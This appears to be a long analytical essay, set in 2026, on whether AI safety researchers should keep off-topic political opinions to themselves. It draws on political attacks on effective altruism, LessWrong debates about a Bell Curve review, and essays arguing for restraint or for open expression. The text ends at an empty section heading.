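Anthropic went to court, and in August a federal judge ruled in its favour, according to PBS News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). But a month later the company lost its fight to remove its designation as a supply-chain risk, Croxton reported in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (2026).

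The dispute was about how the military may use AI, so no rule on off-topic political speech would have prevented it. Hegseth also did not need Anthropic's leaders to call themselves effective altruists. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) noted that neither Amodei nor the company's president, Daniela Amodei, has done so, although Time magazine found deep ties to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders.

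The second confrontation began on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI, and he left two months before he would have gained full rights to his shares. In a thread on X, he accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives and said the people building the technology sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than one in ten. The thread drew over 100 million views in a day, and more than two dozen members of Congress called for action.

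Coxon's warning was about AI and gave no opinion on any other political subject, but it drew political objections. A senior Pentagon official rejected the warning within days, according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026). The following week, the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology, and Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax, according to Scribner. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, described a government effort that cast effective altruists as the enemy.

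### Who drove the attacks

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Tyler Johnston (2026) tried to find out where this wave of criticism came from. He writes for Model Republic, a publication of the Midas Project, which campaigns for more scrutiny of AI companies. His main evidence was activity on X. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts, identified dozens of accounts promoting the criticism, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", attacking METR (a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities), and arguing that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary.

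All nine were old, and Johnston found that each jumped immediately after Coxon's resignation. An essay by Amodei about slowing development of the most advanced AI probably contributed, especially to the attacks on METR. According to Johnston, much of the activity came from an overlapping set of accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry or political operatives working for them. He named the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the *All-In* podcast and three advocacy groups: Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future. He also found prolific critics with no known industry ties, and a few on the left who dismissed talk of danger as industry marketing.

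His method can show when these accounts became active and what they posted, but not what share of all criticism they produced, because he searched for posts that fitted the campaign and then looked at who had written them. He also didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind. Johnston thought the effort was working in many ways, and cited the White House's participation. But he also cited Blue Rose Research polling suggesting that AI had gained more public attention in one week than in the previous year, and noted that many lawmakers had begun to call for regulation.

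Some of the criticism was probably paid for. In November, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers who were likely paid, over more than a year, to promote articles favourable to the AI industry, including attacks on "AI doomers". Most of their posts didn't mention a sponsor, but one named Build American AI, a group with connections to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

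### Past speech and private lives as ammunition

Most of these attacks relied on labels, but some critics went back through what members had said and how they lived.

The best example of off-topic political speech causing trouble for a safety organisation concerns METR. In *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), the Foundation for Freedom Online, which campaigns against what it calls the censorship industry, objected to proposals for placing outside safety evaluators inside AI companies. It attacked METR partly because the organisation's chief executive had advocated open borders, which it called a fringe position. It also singled out an unnamed safety researcher who, it said, had once favoured special measures to censor Trump. Neither opinion has anything to do with testing AI models, but the foundation used both to argue that supposedly neutral experts were partisans. It used METR's collaboration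 with the RAND Corporation, which gets more than half of its funding from the federal government, to support the same argument. The chief executive's view on borders gave the report one of its more effective points, but most of its case did not depend on it.

Other critics accused the field of nearly the opposite politics. Eight days after Coxon resigned, Ian Duncan, a software engineer, published *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026), a long essay on the rationalist community. His charges include race science, abusive psychological experiments and a fondness for autocracy. He calls rationalists a social scene whose friendships, funding and sexual relationships run through the organisations that now want the public's trust, though he doesn't claim that they are conspiring. He argues that readers should know about the scene before they judge Coxon's warning. Much of his material isn't political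 speech. A rule about political posts on X wouldn't have affected, for example, the winter ceremony he describes in Berkeley in December 2025, where Raymond Arnold, the LessWrong moderator, told nearly 500 people in a breaking voice that he didn't think humanity was going to make it.

*AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California* (2026), by a newsletter writer who publishes as SE Gyges, goes further and claims that Yudkowsky and the people around him are the true centre of the field and shouldn't make policy. Gyges relies on accusations about their private lives and on Yudkowsky's writings, such as a 2023 article in Time in which he wrote that preventing human extinction by AI was worth some risk of nuclear war. Everyone else in AI safety, according to Gyges, is in effect a "smokescreen" for this group, which would include a professor who had never met any of them. No other critic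 in these cases states reputational spillover so openly, or recommends it as the right way to judge the field.

Yet Gyges also quotes an OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, who evidently despised the scene but still valued the ideas. Roon made the same accusation about a sex cult and said it was one reason that people didn't take Yudkowsky and his colleagues seriously. In the same exchange, roon called Yudkowsky a good man and one of the most powerful philosophers of the century.

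The AI researcher Ben Goertzel at first took Coxon's resignation more or less at face value. He changed his mind after he and his son looked into Coxon's background, as he explains in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026). He concluded that Coxon had worried about AI long before he joined either company, belonged to an organised ideological network, and had timed his exit with its help. Goertzel accepted that Coxon was technically able and that his fears seemed sincere. Of all the critics in 2026, Goertzel comes closest to recording a change of mind caused by association, but the association was with a group whose warnings he already had little patience for.

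### Documented and feared consequences

| Case | Documented | Feared or claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's email | Condemnation by two institutions, a university investigation, and a few people's statements that they thought less of the movement | That tolerating such language, or punishing it, would drive people away |
| Manifest 2024 | Hostile press coverage, and a critic who felt safer under a pseudonym | That the public would connect effective altruism with race science |
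| Good Ventures | Lightcone's loss of a major funder | That most of the field's founders could no longer get money, and that grantees would censor themselves |
| The attacks of 2026 | Officials' use of "effective altruism" as a term of abuse, and a report that cited a chief executive's views on borders | That the attacks would discredit the case for regulating AI |

The strongest evidence that members' reputations can harm the community comes from funding, but Moskovitz had funded much of the field and knew many of the people involved. A professor without those ties might care less about a conference she hadn't attended, or might be quicker to assume the worst.

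The evidence about true outsiders comes mostly from people who set out to criticise the field. Their essays and posts show which facts a hostile writer can use. These included members' off-topic speech, but also funding, friendships, religious-looking ceremonies and sex. How ordinary readers reacted is unknown. The critics also contradicted one another. Some portrayed AI safety as a project of the woke left and others as a refuge for racists, and both groups could find members whose words fitted their description.

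None of the four cases records an academic leaving alignment research, or deciding against starting it, because of something a member said. Of the academics who do appear, Miller stayed and argued that the movement should tolerate more offence. David Thorstad, a philosopher formerly at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, wrote a series of blog posts on what he regards as racism in these communities, including one about Manifest and one about LessWrong. He continued to study the movement's ideas and helped to edit *Essays on Longtermism*, an academic collection to which some of its leading thinkers contributed.

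## The case for restraint

People who favour restraint base their argument on how reputations work and what happened to other causes. They seldom claim to know a professor who stayed out of AI safety because of somebody's political posts. One of the most detailed versions of their argument came out of a quarrel over a book review.

### A review of *The Bell Curve*

*The Bell Curve* (1994), by Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray, is about intelligence and social class in America. It is notorious for its claims about race, and many scholarly articles have criticized it. The LessWrong user lsusr posted *[Book Review] “The Bell Curve” by Charles Murray* (2021), a largely approving summary that covered race along with schooling, jobs and crime. Ruby, a moderator, left the review up but kept it off the front page. Ruby thought that blocking it would give "the fear of adversaries too much control"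 over what members could investigate.

Two users objected at length. One, anon03, wanted members to be able to have "polite boring truth-seeking arguments" without guilt by association. Anon03 considered the "minimal reputational risk of being publicly IRL known as a lesswrong participant" a public good that every post like this one endangered. Anon03 didn't ask for a ban, but thought the reviewer could have published on another site and linked to it, picked a less provocative title, taken the book's critics seriously and avoided wording that seemed to equate intelligence with moral worth. Another user doubted that a link would protect anybody, since a journalist could follow it. Anon03 replied that people judge a site that hosts racist material much more harshly than one that links to it.

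The other objector, Rafael Harth, did want to ban posts about the book. He thought the kind of rule he had in mind would remove fewer than five posts a year, far fewer than the forum's existing norm against politics did.

A third user, steven0461, argued that where a post appears might matter even to people who never read it, because even very smart people dismiss ideas on the grounds that "this is on the same website as something offensive". Another commenter imagined LessWrong correctly working out that a safe AI needs a certain component. A member of an AI project mentions the finding to the project's leader, who vaguely remembers it as a pet issue of "those Bell Curve bros" and ignores it. The AI then causes human extinction. The leader has limited time and, as busy researchers often do, uses the source of an idea to decide whether to look into it. He isn't hostile to safety, and nobody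 in the story has read the review or been offended by it.

### From a book review to fewer papers

Harth first described three more immediate dangers. A potential contributor might hear that LessWrong was a home for racists and never visit. Somebody on the left who was sympathetic to effective altruism might decide that no work on existential risk deserved support. Or the review might attract far-right commenters, and then a hostile article in the New York Times.

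Harth challenged readers to weigh these costs against the benefits, using made-up numbers if necessary, and later gave his own. He put the lost contributor at −5, and the alienated sympathiser and the hostile article at −20 each. He put being able to discuss the book on LessWrong at +1, and the people such openness might attract at +2. The total is −42, but only the −5 is for a newcomer who stays away, because Harth was more afraid of losing existing sympathisers and of bad publicity.

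He also eventually gave up most of the claim about newcomers. Other users persuaded him that the review was about as likely to attract people as to put them off. He was left with a longer and more speculative chain of events:

1. Every couple of months, somebody posts something like the review on LessWrong.
2. One or two people object, most others decide that censorship would be worse, and nothing changes.
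3. The forum never develops a rule about such posts or prepares for a political backlash.
4. Ten, twenty or forty years later, the public comes to associate worry about advanced AI with opposition to social justice.
5. The worry loses status, the big AI companies take safety far less seriously, and "maybe we have fewer people writing papers on alignment".

Harth put the probability of anything like this at well below 50%, because so many things had to go wrong together, but he thought it was still likely enough to act on. He considered waiting dangerous because a critic could find the review decades later, even if LessWrong had changed its rules by then. Someone had already saved a copy in an internet archive and linked to it in the comments. Harth imagined Elon Musk making AI risk a mainstream subject in about 15 years, after which someone would dig through LessWrong's history.

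Parts of Harth's forecast came true in less than five years. By September 2026 AI risk was a mainstream subject, and at least one long hostile essay had cited race science among the rationalist community's faults. But the American government's attacks that autumn came from the right, and critics tied AI safety to the "woke left" at least as readily as to racism. There is also no sign yet that fewer people are working on alignment, since the number of technical safety workers roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025. The forecast runs into the 2060s, so none of this refutes it. But these events suggest that nobody in 2021 could tell which political side would turn against the field, and that a rule designed to placate one side might not have helped with the other.

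The thread mentions one real person whom the field may have lost. Harth knew a committed effective altruist, technically very able, who regarded everything close to LessWrong as poisonous. She objected to sexism rather than racism, and he didn't say whether she would otherwise have gone into alignment.

### Is LessWrong a route into the field?

The user who argued with Harth longest explained recruitment differently. In this account, the people best suited to AI safety are unusually drawn to sceptical argument, and most of them arrive at LessWrong with no interest in AI. They come because the politics around them frustrates them, and they stay because they can discuss subjects that other places avoid. They pick up the community's concern about AI later, and some make a career of it. On this view, a stricter rule would drive them away before they became concerned about AI.

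The user was generalising from personal experience. One other person reported having committed to the community for these reasons, and felt more accepted there than in trans spaces that tried hard to be welcoming. Harth had stayed for the quality of the discussion and didn't think the subjects had mattered. With so few cases on each side, the user proposed a survey, which would have been far more informative than the rest of the thread. It would ask people who had left the site, or who took part only a little, which content had bothered them and whether they would return without it. Current members would have to answer the opposite question.

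The same user also doubted that the argument mattered much for AI safety, because researchers already had the Alignment Forum and various non-profits, and it was unclear whether LessWrong was an important source of new researchers. Harth offered himself as a counterexample. The Alignment Forum had invited him to join because of a series of posts on LessWrong, which he said he would never have written if the two sites hadn't been connected. He also named Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, as a clearer success. By then Harth was trying to enter the field through academia, working on interpretability because other researchers already recognised it as worthwhile.

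If LessWrong is a minor route into the field, the review can't have turned away many recruits who visited the site. But the site's reputation can still affect how people who never visit it see AI safety. The project leader in the story about the missing component had only heard of LessWrong. If the route is minor, the case against restraint is also weaker, because most of the people a stricter rule drove away would not have become researchers.

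One user argued that LessWrong was too small to attract a hostile campaign. Others cited traffic figures indicating that Astral Codex Ten, whose predecessor the New York Times had already written about, was only about 1.7 times LessWrong's size. The user conceded that LessWrong's readership was much larger than expected.

### The asteroid and the climate

The review was about a taboo subject, and Harth worried mostly about how the left would react to it. Two essays from 2026 make a broader case that applies equally to opinions half the country shares.

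*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* begins with an astronomer who has found an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth in 2035. She goes on television, testifies before Congress and founds an institute to deflect it. Between appearances, she posts constantly about zoning reform. Her opinions may be correct, but people who see them will wonder, "how real can the asteroid be?" They will begin to think of it as one more political cause instead of an emergency.

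A reader tested this against the example of Richard Stallman, the free-software campaigner, who posts about foreign politics, child development and terminology, among other subjects. The reader still had no doubt that Stallman saw climate change as a threat to civilisation, and thought that people who spend decades trying to save the world should also spend some time making it worth living in. The essay's writer replied that some people are more annoying than others, but that each unrelated opinion drives away some listeners for no gain. The writer saw Stallman as a warning especially to technical people, who may assume that being right about software makes them right about everything else. The reader, though sympathetic to Stallman, admitted finding his pettier disputes irritating.

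The essay's main historical evidence is climate change. Activists presented it as a threat to everybody's children, but it still became partisan in America. The writer gives two causes unrelated to activists' manners: industries that stood to lose money spent decades portraying climate policy as a left-wing hobby, and the proposed remedies, such as regulation and international agreements, resembled what the left already wanted. Activists then made things worse by taking up one unrelated cause after another. Republicans who might have been persuaded concluded that climate policy was part of a package they disliked.

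The writer concludes that bipartisan support is unstable, because opponents will keep trying to destroy it, and that universal slogans can't protect it. AI safety has similar weaknesses, since it threatens rich companies and its advocates call for regulation. Some rationalists think of themselves as a "Grey tribe", separate from both American political camps, but the writer doubts that the public can tell them from the left.

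One commenter found this history too simple, pointing out that supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing British party, are split almost evenly over action on climate change. The commenter expected AI safety to divide nationalists from internationalists instead of left from right. The argument also has a gap, because the essay gives no estimate of how much the activists' other causes helped make climate change partisan. Industry money and left-sounding remedies might have been enough to lose the Republicans even if activists had kept quiet about everything else.

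The writer's practical demands are fairly modest. Organisations should be formally nonpartisan, and the field should cultivate champions on both left and right. For individuals, the writer proposes a cultural norm that people in more public roles keep more of their "pet causes" to themselves. A doctoral student with forty followers could post almost anything, while the head of a safety institute could post very little about anything but AI.

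### What a professional has to lose

The second essay is by a physicist who left technical safety research to work on messaging at ControlAI, a group that campaigns for an international ban on superintelligent AI. The physicist divides public figures into influencers and professionals. An influencer's audience cares about the person and wants his opinion on everything. A professional's audience listens because of what she knows or whom she represents, so she depends on credibility instead of popularity. People who warn about AI are professionals in this sense, but many post like influencers.

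The physicist avoids taking sides by using an invented controversy over a species of worm. An AI expert called Steve has followers on both sides of it, and others who avoid the subject. If he attacks the worms, he loses some of the followers who like them and makes concern about AI look like an anti-worm position. AI companies can quote him the next time he approaches a pro-worm politician, and can use his words against his colleagues. He also changes nobody's mind about worms, because his followers never came to him for opinions on them.

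The physicist's real example is a public conversation between Senator Bernie Sanders and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for research that led to modern AI. Hinton mentioned the invasion of the US Capitol to illustrate the power of persuasion. Sanders, who probably agreed with him, paused and changed the subject. The physicist thinks Sanders knew that Hinton was valuable as a scientist and was damaging himself by commenting on politics. That may be right, but Sanders could have had other reasons.

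This advice leaves experts a good deal of freedom. They can say what they like to friends, keep private accounts and attend council meetings as ordinary citizens. They can also voice uncontentious opinions, such as a general liking for technology, to answer the charge that they are Luddites. Anyone who cares more about the worms should work on worms. An expert asked about something else can say it is outside her expertise. The physicist considers this a luxury, because politicians have to hold a position on everything.

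### Spending a shared reputation

Steve's post hurts his colleagues' credibility, although they didn't write it. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* calls this a "tax on the mission", which reduces the credibility that all members share. That shared credibility is close to what anon03 meant by a public good.

A hypothetical example shows why good intentions might not be enough. Suppose a political post gives its author a gain of 1, in attention or satisfaction, but each of 500 colleagues loses 0.01 because some outsiders think slightly less of everybody in the field. The colleagues lose 500 × 0.01 = 5 in total, so the group is worse off by 4 even though the author gains. If all 501 people write one such post, each gains 1 from their own post and loses 5 from the others', so each ends up worse off by 4. They would all be better off if nobody posted, but each can still gain by posting.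 This is the usual argument for having a norm instead of leaving the decision to each person.

The result depends on the harm to each colleague. At 0.002 the gain and the loss cancel out, and at 0.001 the group has a net gain of 0.5. Supporters of restraint haven't measured this harm, and it probably varies widely. A famous person's post could harm colleagues far more than an unknown student's, which is a reason to ask for more restraint from people in public roles. A single post may also do less harm as the field grows, because outsiders have more members to judge the field by. Some posts may help colleagues, if they show a suspicious outsider that the field includes people like her.

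### Hidden politics and distrusted experts

Some readers of the ControlAI essay thought silence wouldn't protect anyone's credibility. One called the essay's advice folk wisdom from a class of experts who have lost much of their influence. This reader thought an expert might as well be open about her politics, because people are very good at guessing them even if she never reveals them. The setting in which she speaks gives them away, for instance when officials want her support for something they already plan to do.

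The reader and an opponent both cited doctors who warned against gatherings during the Covid pandemic but excused protests for social justice. The opponent thought the doctors had lost trust because they mixed politics into supposedly neutral advice. The reader thought the real problem was that they seemed to imply a good cause made infection less likely, when they should have said openly that the protests carried a risk and that they considered the cause worth it. Either way, the doctors' politics affected their medical advice. A machine-learning researcher's opinion on housing has no such connection to her results, so the episode is a poor guide to off-topic posts.

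Another reader observed that influencers now shape elections and policy, while trust in professionals has fallen to a record low. The reader added that scientists had tried keeping to their expertise on climate change and vaccines, and it hadn't worked. A defender of the essay replied that more than 100 British politicians had signed ControlAI's statement on the risk of extinction, which would have seemed impossible two years earlier. The signatures show that a disciplined campaign can succeed, but not that discipline was the reason, because AI also became much more capable and better known during those years.

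### Enemies and allies

Opponents may also make AI safety partisan whatever its members post. One reader thought Hegseth's attack on effective altruism had already made the ControlAI advice look dated. The physicist answered that the attack was what happens when experts wander into partisan politics. That reply is weak, since Anthropic's quarrel with the Defense Department was about the military use of its own models. A better defence is that restraint gives opponents less material, though it won't stop their attacks. Without a METR executive's support for open borders to cite, critics would still have attacked METR, but with one fewer argument.

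At the end of November, the LessWrong user garrison (2026) raised a more fundamental challenge in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, arguing that partisan support helps a cause that is already popular. Politicians who embrace such a cause improve their own image without hurting the cause's. Trump retreated on tariffs and on what garrison calls the occupation of Minneapolis, both times under intense partisan criticism, because his policies were unpopular. When Sanders came out against Flock cameras, which read licence plates, many right-wing users of X agreed with him while insisting that they disliked him. In garrison's view, aggressive regulation of AI companies is now popular enough to work the same way. Trump may be the only person who can order a pause in AI development. He is more likely to act if many people with large audiences demand it, and many of the biggest audiences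 are partisan.

Tariffs and immigration already divided the parties, so they provide little evidence about an issue that isn't yet associated with either party. The cameras are a closer match, but the only evidence about them is posts on X. Climate policy supports the opposite conclusion, and it resembles AI regulation in an important way, because in both cases a rich industry would lose money and can pay to change people's minds.

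The two sides are closer than they first appear. garrison defends partisan groups that campaign on AI, but does not defend safety researchers who post about housing. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* also calls for champions in both parties. They disagree mainly about whether the movement should work through openly partisan organisations. garrison thinks donors can safely fund groups on both sides, as corporations do, unless they are as well known for partisanship as George Soros or Charles Koch.

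A commenter on the asteroid essay believed that keeping away from the left had already done serious damage. The commenter argued that people who worried about AI but lacked the left's suspicion of business had joined AI companies as "enablers", and that those companies were now racing one another. If these people had been part of the left, the commenter argued, they would have opposed the companies from outside. The essay's writer thought that most employees of AI companies were fairly apolitical and that much of the left regarded AI as a scam that didn't work. The writer saw little sense in joining a movement that rejected the basic premise, and also listed Republicans worried about AI, including Josh Hawley and Ron DeSantis.

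The commenter raises a real difficulty for restraint. Political allies often expect support on other subjects in return, and a movement that takes positions only on AI has little to offer them. The essay answers that Republicans will hold power until at least 2028, and that the field needs to keep their support if AI is advancing as fast as its members believe.

### From voters to professors

Both 2026 essays are about winning over voters and politicians. Parts of the argument apply poorly to a professor choosing a research topic.

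Steve's audience is divided over worms, so he loses people whichever side he takes. But American academics are mostly left of centre, so a post in favour of immigration would offend few of them, while a post about race and intelligence could offend many. Somebody who cared only about recruiting American professors would therefore restrict taboo claims and conservative opinions more than progressive ones. The essays avoid this result because they are also concerned with winning Republican support. Even-handed restraint makes sense as a strategy for Congress, but the worry about academics adds little to the case for it, except for the few conservatives Yudkowsky had in mind in 2007.

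The asteroid comparison is also weaker for academics. Voters have to believe in the emergency before they will support drastic laws, but a professor can study interpretability because it is interesting, so she may not care whether a colleague who posts about zoning sincerely expects a catastrophe.

The argument about credibility may carry over better to academics. A researcher who agreed with the ControlAI essay applied it to science, arguing that understanding even a tiny subfield takes enormous work, so the more subjects people have opinions on, the less thought they can have given to each, and colleagues learn to discount whatever they say. Many academics share this respect for narrow expertise, but unlike most senators, they can also read a paper and judge it for themselves. Researchers have tested part of this argument in experiments on scientists' credibility.

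Guilt by association could matter more to a professor than to a voter. A voter can support an AI bill without anyone knowing, but a professor who takes up alignment does so under her own name, in front of colleagues who review her papers and decide on her promotion. According to one participant in the *Bell Curve* thread, the Alignment Forum has its own web address partly so that researchers who wouldn't want to publish on LessWrong can publish "someplace classier". So at least some people close to the site expected researchers to worry about being associated with it, and thought a separate address would reassure them without anybody having to post less.

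## The case for open expression

While supporters of restraint worry that a political post might lose the field listeners, people who favour open expression worry more that silence would harm its thinking. Few of them claim that off-topic posts attract professors, and some would accept losing a few people for better ideas. Their arguments differ in how much speech they justify, because a reason to let researchers think about anything isn't always a reason for them to post about it on X.

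### Thunder before lightning

The best-known argument is that beliefs are connected, so a taboo on one subject damages reasoning about others. Scott Alexander made it in *Kolmogorov Complicity And The Parable Of Lightning* (2017), a response to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *The Kolmogorov option*. Aaronson's essay is about the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. As Alexander describes it, Kolmogorov said whatever the government wanted about politics and pursued the truth in everything else. He stayed safe, made major discoveries and gained enough standing to protect other scientists, including Jewish ones.

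Alexander doubts that many people are so shrewd. Leonid Kantorovich, another Soviet mathematician, realised that one of his results could improve the planned economy and wrote to Stalin's government to explain what it was doing wrong. Historians are amazed that he survived. Alexander guesses that Kantorovich believed the official line that Stalin welcomed criticism.

In the parable, governments and churches everywhere decree that thunder comes before lightning. Nothing practical depends on the order, and even meteorologists barely care. Alexander thinks the decree would still do great harm:

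1. Nobody can say that the belief is false but that polite people pretend otherwise. Everyone has to present it as an honest finding.
2. Literal-minded people take it for an honest mistake and try to correct it. The most curious are the likeliest to do this, because they notice that rain can't slow light down that much.
3. The authorities punish them, and then the teachers and schools that taught them to ask questions. Worse teachers replace the good ones.
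4. Opponents use the offenders to discredit their other beliefs. If people who worry about global warming are also more likely to be right about lightning, their enemies can say that the worry attracts cranks.
5. Physicists have to calculate the speed of light one way in storms and another way everywhere else, and people stop expecting facts to fit together.

The fourth step is reputational spillover. In the dispute over *The Bell Curve*, Rafael Harth wanted to prevent such spillover by removing the offending post, while Alexander blames the taboo for it.

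The first reader to comment on the essay, hnau, thought the comparison was unfair. Anyone can check the order of thunder and lightning, and a false belief about it does nothing for the society that holds it. Medieval Christianity and Soviet communism were harder to test and presumably served some purpose. A person who attacks such a belief in the name of truth may unwittingly take sides in a power struggle or wreck a useful institution.

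Other readers suggested a real case, the Soviet campaign against genetics led by the agronomist Trofim Lysenko. According to one of them, a Soviet paper reported that a repeat of Gregor Mendel's experiment on inheritance, with fairly small samples, had contradicted his laws. Kolmogorov published a proof that the results confirmed the laws once chance variation was taken into account, and Lysenko responded by declaring mathematics and biology separate realms. If this account is right, a taboo on genetics did spread to probability theory, much as Alexander would predict. It also means that Kolmogorov, the model of discretion, spoke out when a political doctrine affected his own field.

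But Soviet mathematics remained excellent, so the damage had limits. A taboo on discussing immigration might distort a researcher's thinking about wages, and then about what AI will do to jobs, but it seems unlikely to distort her research on interpretability. People also leave questions alone without lying about them. During the argument over Manifest, one forum user wrote that a commitment to truth doesn't oblige anyone to look into everything. He chose not to investigate genetic differences between groups because he saw little value in knowing and would feel bound to report whatever he found.

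The restraint view also avoids most of the harm in the parable, because its rules can be explained openly and don't require anyone to profess a false belief. A safety organisation can ask its staff not to post about immigration and give reputation as the reason, and even Kantorovich would have understood that. The parable fits unwritten rules better, such as the one Oliver Habryka believes the field's largest funder enforces, because a literal-minded applicant has no way to learn about them.

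Alexander himself recommends discretion. He calls Kolmogorov's approach a band-aid, but thinks it is better than nothing when people can't get rid of an orthodoxy. He wants discreet people to form a "whisper network" that tells newcomers which opinions are dangerous to voice, reassures them that doubt doesn't make them evil, and gets them through their provocative phase quickly. Most of the time its members would "stay quiet and do good work in their own fields". Advocates of restraint ask for much the same public behaviour. Alexander mainly defends thinking freely, with other people to talk to, and leaves room for only an occasional, carefully chosen public protest.

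### Reputation and public relations

Anna Salamon of the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, objects to the calculation that often motivates discretion. In her early 2021 LessWrong post, *“PR” is corrosive; “reputation” is not*, she distinguishes managing PR from maintaining a reputation, though the two look alike.

In Salamon's account, people who protect their reputation, or honour, follow fixed standards and try to be known for it. Her example is the Lannisters in *Game of Thrones*, who always pay their debts. People who manage PR have no such standard. They try to predict which words will upset others, especially journalists, and avoid them. Salamon thinks that this makes people afraid of imagined threats and tends to stop them from communicating at all. It also makes them depend on consultants, whereas people can judge for themselves what their honour requires.

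One later reviewer of Salamon's post agreed that a person can finish meeting a standard but can never finish trying not to upset anybody. The reviewer was less sure that "honour" and "PR" were the right names for these two tasks, and thought readers should treat the fear of shadows as a hypothesis to test on themselves. Another reviewer, Akash, wrote in January 2023 that the post had become extremely relevant because effective altruists were arguing so much about PR. He also thought that a strange status hierarchy in the Bay Area's AI safety scene was a significant barrier to progress. Salamon gives no real cases, and Akash wished she had included stories from her own life.

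Critics argued that honour is a vague standard. One wrote that five people asked to define it would give at least three answers, and that society may later change its own answer. Another said that PR exists to deal with antagonists who distort what people say, while honour only works with an audience that judges in good faith.

Many outsiders aren't hostile but don't look closely enough to judge anyone's honour. One LessWrong commenter knew of a person with "enormous cultural influence" who had been interested in the rationalists. This person looked no further after a researcher at Google said, wrongly in the commenter's view, that the movement was associated with the alt-right. The story is second-hand and the people in it are unnamed, but it describes a loss that good conduct couldn't have prevented, because the person never saw how anyone in the movement behaved.

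Salamon's distinction counts against trying to work out, post by post, how angry people will be, but not against following a fixed rule. A researcher could decide to speak publicly only about what she has studied, and keep to that for years until she was known for it. This is close to what the ControlAI essay asks of experts. Her rule would be a standard of honour in Salamon's sense, and it would also stop her from posting her opinions on immigration on X.

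Salamon would choose a different standard. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, she wrote that she wants a movement whose members "hold their heads up, say what they think is true". She argued that effective altruism's strength lies almost entirely in its members' ability to reason together and trust one another's words. She thought that finding the right problem could multiply their impact by orders of magnitude, and she doubted that money and followers were worth as much. She said the comparison wasn't obvious and invited others to help her estimate it.

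Nick Laing took the other side in a debate under Nathan Young's forum post *Truth-seeking vs Influence-seeking* (2024), written after Manifest. He argued that truth and influence are each useless without the other, since a perfect alignment strategy achieves nothing if nobody adopts it. He thought the movement would lose little truth by avoiding "a few relatively unimportant topics" that carry a high risk of scandal.

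If Laing is right, a community's impact behaves like the quality of its ideas multiplied by its influence. Suppose that discussing a few inflammatory topics in public makes its ideas 1% better but reduces its influence by 5%. Its impact falls to 1.01 × 0.95, or about 96% of what it was. To make up for the lost influence, its ideas would have to improve by a little over 5%. Salamon may be right that good reasoning is worth far more than followers, but this case depends on how much reasoning improves from discussing these particular topics, and from doing so publicly rather than privately, which nobody has measured.

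### The field's disreputable founders

Another argument for open expression comes from the field's history. Young doubted that effective altruism would have many of its best ideas if it had always kept away from people with awful ones. As examples, he said that the philosopher Peter Singer advocates killing disabled children, that Nick Bostrom partly advocates a global police state, and that Eliezer Yudkowsky doesn't think babies are conscious. These descriptions are simplifications, and Singer's argument concerns newborn infants, not children in general. But all three men greatly influenced the movement, and strict standards of respectability might have excluded each of them.

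Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who used to work on governance at OpenAI, made a similar argument about the future when people criticised Manifest's guest list. He believes that a community which selects people for obeying every taboo also selects against original thinkers. He would rather take what is valuable from someone and leave the rest. He added that taboos tend to expand because invoking one is an easy way to win an argument. He also said that enforcing them drives out people who defend open inquiry on principle.

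Salamon makes a related argument about research. She describes AI safety as lacking an agreed paradigm, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's term for the shared foundations of a mature science. In such a field, outsiders can't reliably tell which work will matter. Salamon therefore wants researchers to follow their own sense of what is promising, without having to make it look respectable to funders. She accepts that this would typically waste more effort, in return for a better chance of a breakthrough.

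These arguments conflate two kinds of disreputable idea. Jason, another participant in Young's debate, agreed that people once dismissed research on AI risk and the suffering of wild animals as weird or stupid, but said they reacted very differently to scientific racism. Laing couldn't find evidence that the weird topics had reduced the movement's influence, and thought that AI might even have increased it. Salamon's argument supports protecting a strange research programme, but it doesn't obviously extend to the researcher's posts about feminism. Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation stopped funding the rationalists, complained of something like a purity test, in which the community welcomed the most extreme people as long as they held one correct unpopular opinion. He preferred to focus on the correct unpopular opinions that mattered most.

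Alexander suggests why the two kinds might come from the same people. Giordano Bruno, whom the Inquisition burned in 1600, believed that the stars were other suns and also denied that Christ was divine. The Church objected mainly to the second belief, but in Alexander's view someone who doubts the accepted account of the stars will doubt the Bible too. If he is right, a community that wants people like Bruno has to accept that they will doubt a lot of things. They don't have to voice every doubt, though, and Alexander says the best anyone can hope for is a Bruno who knows which ones to keep quiet about. A norm against posting would then mostly exclude original thinkers who can't or won't hold back. There may be some, as Geoffrey Miller warned after Bostrom's apology, but nobody has counted them.

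The founders' example may also matter less now. Ngo himself says that willingness to break with accepted norms was most useful in the field's early years, up to about 2013, and that later work demands other qualities. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the movement may need a broader base to achieve its goals. That is a reason to recruit people unlike the founders, though a research field may not need the same recruits as a mass movement.

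### People who stay away from an open community

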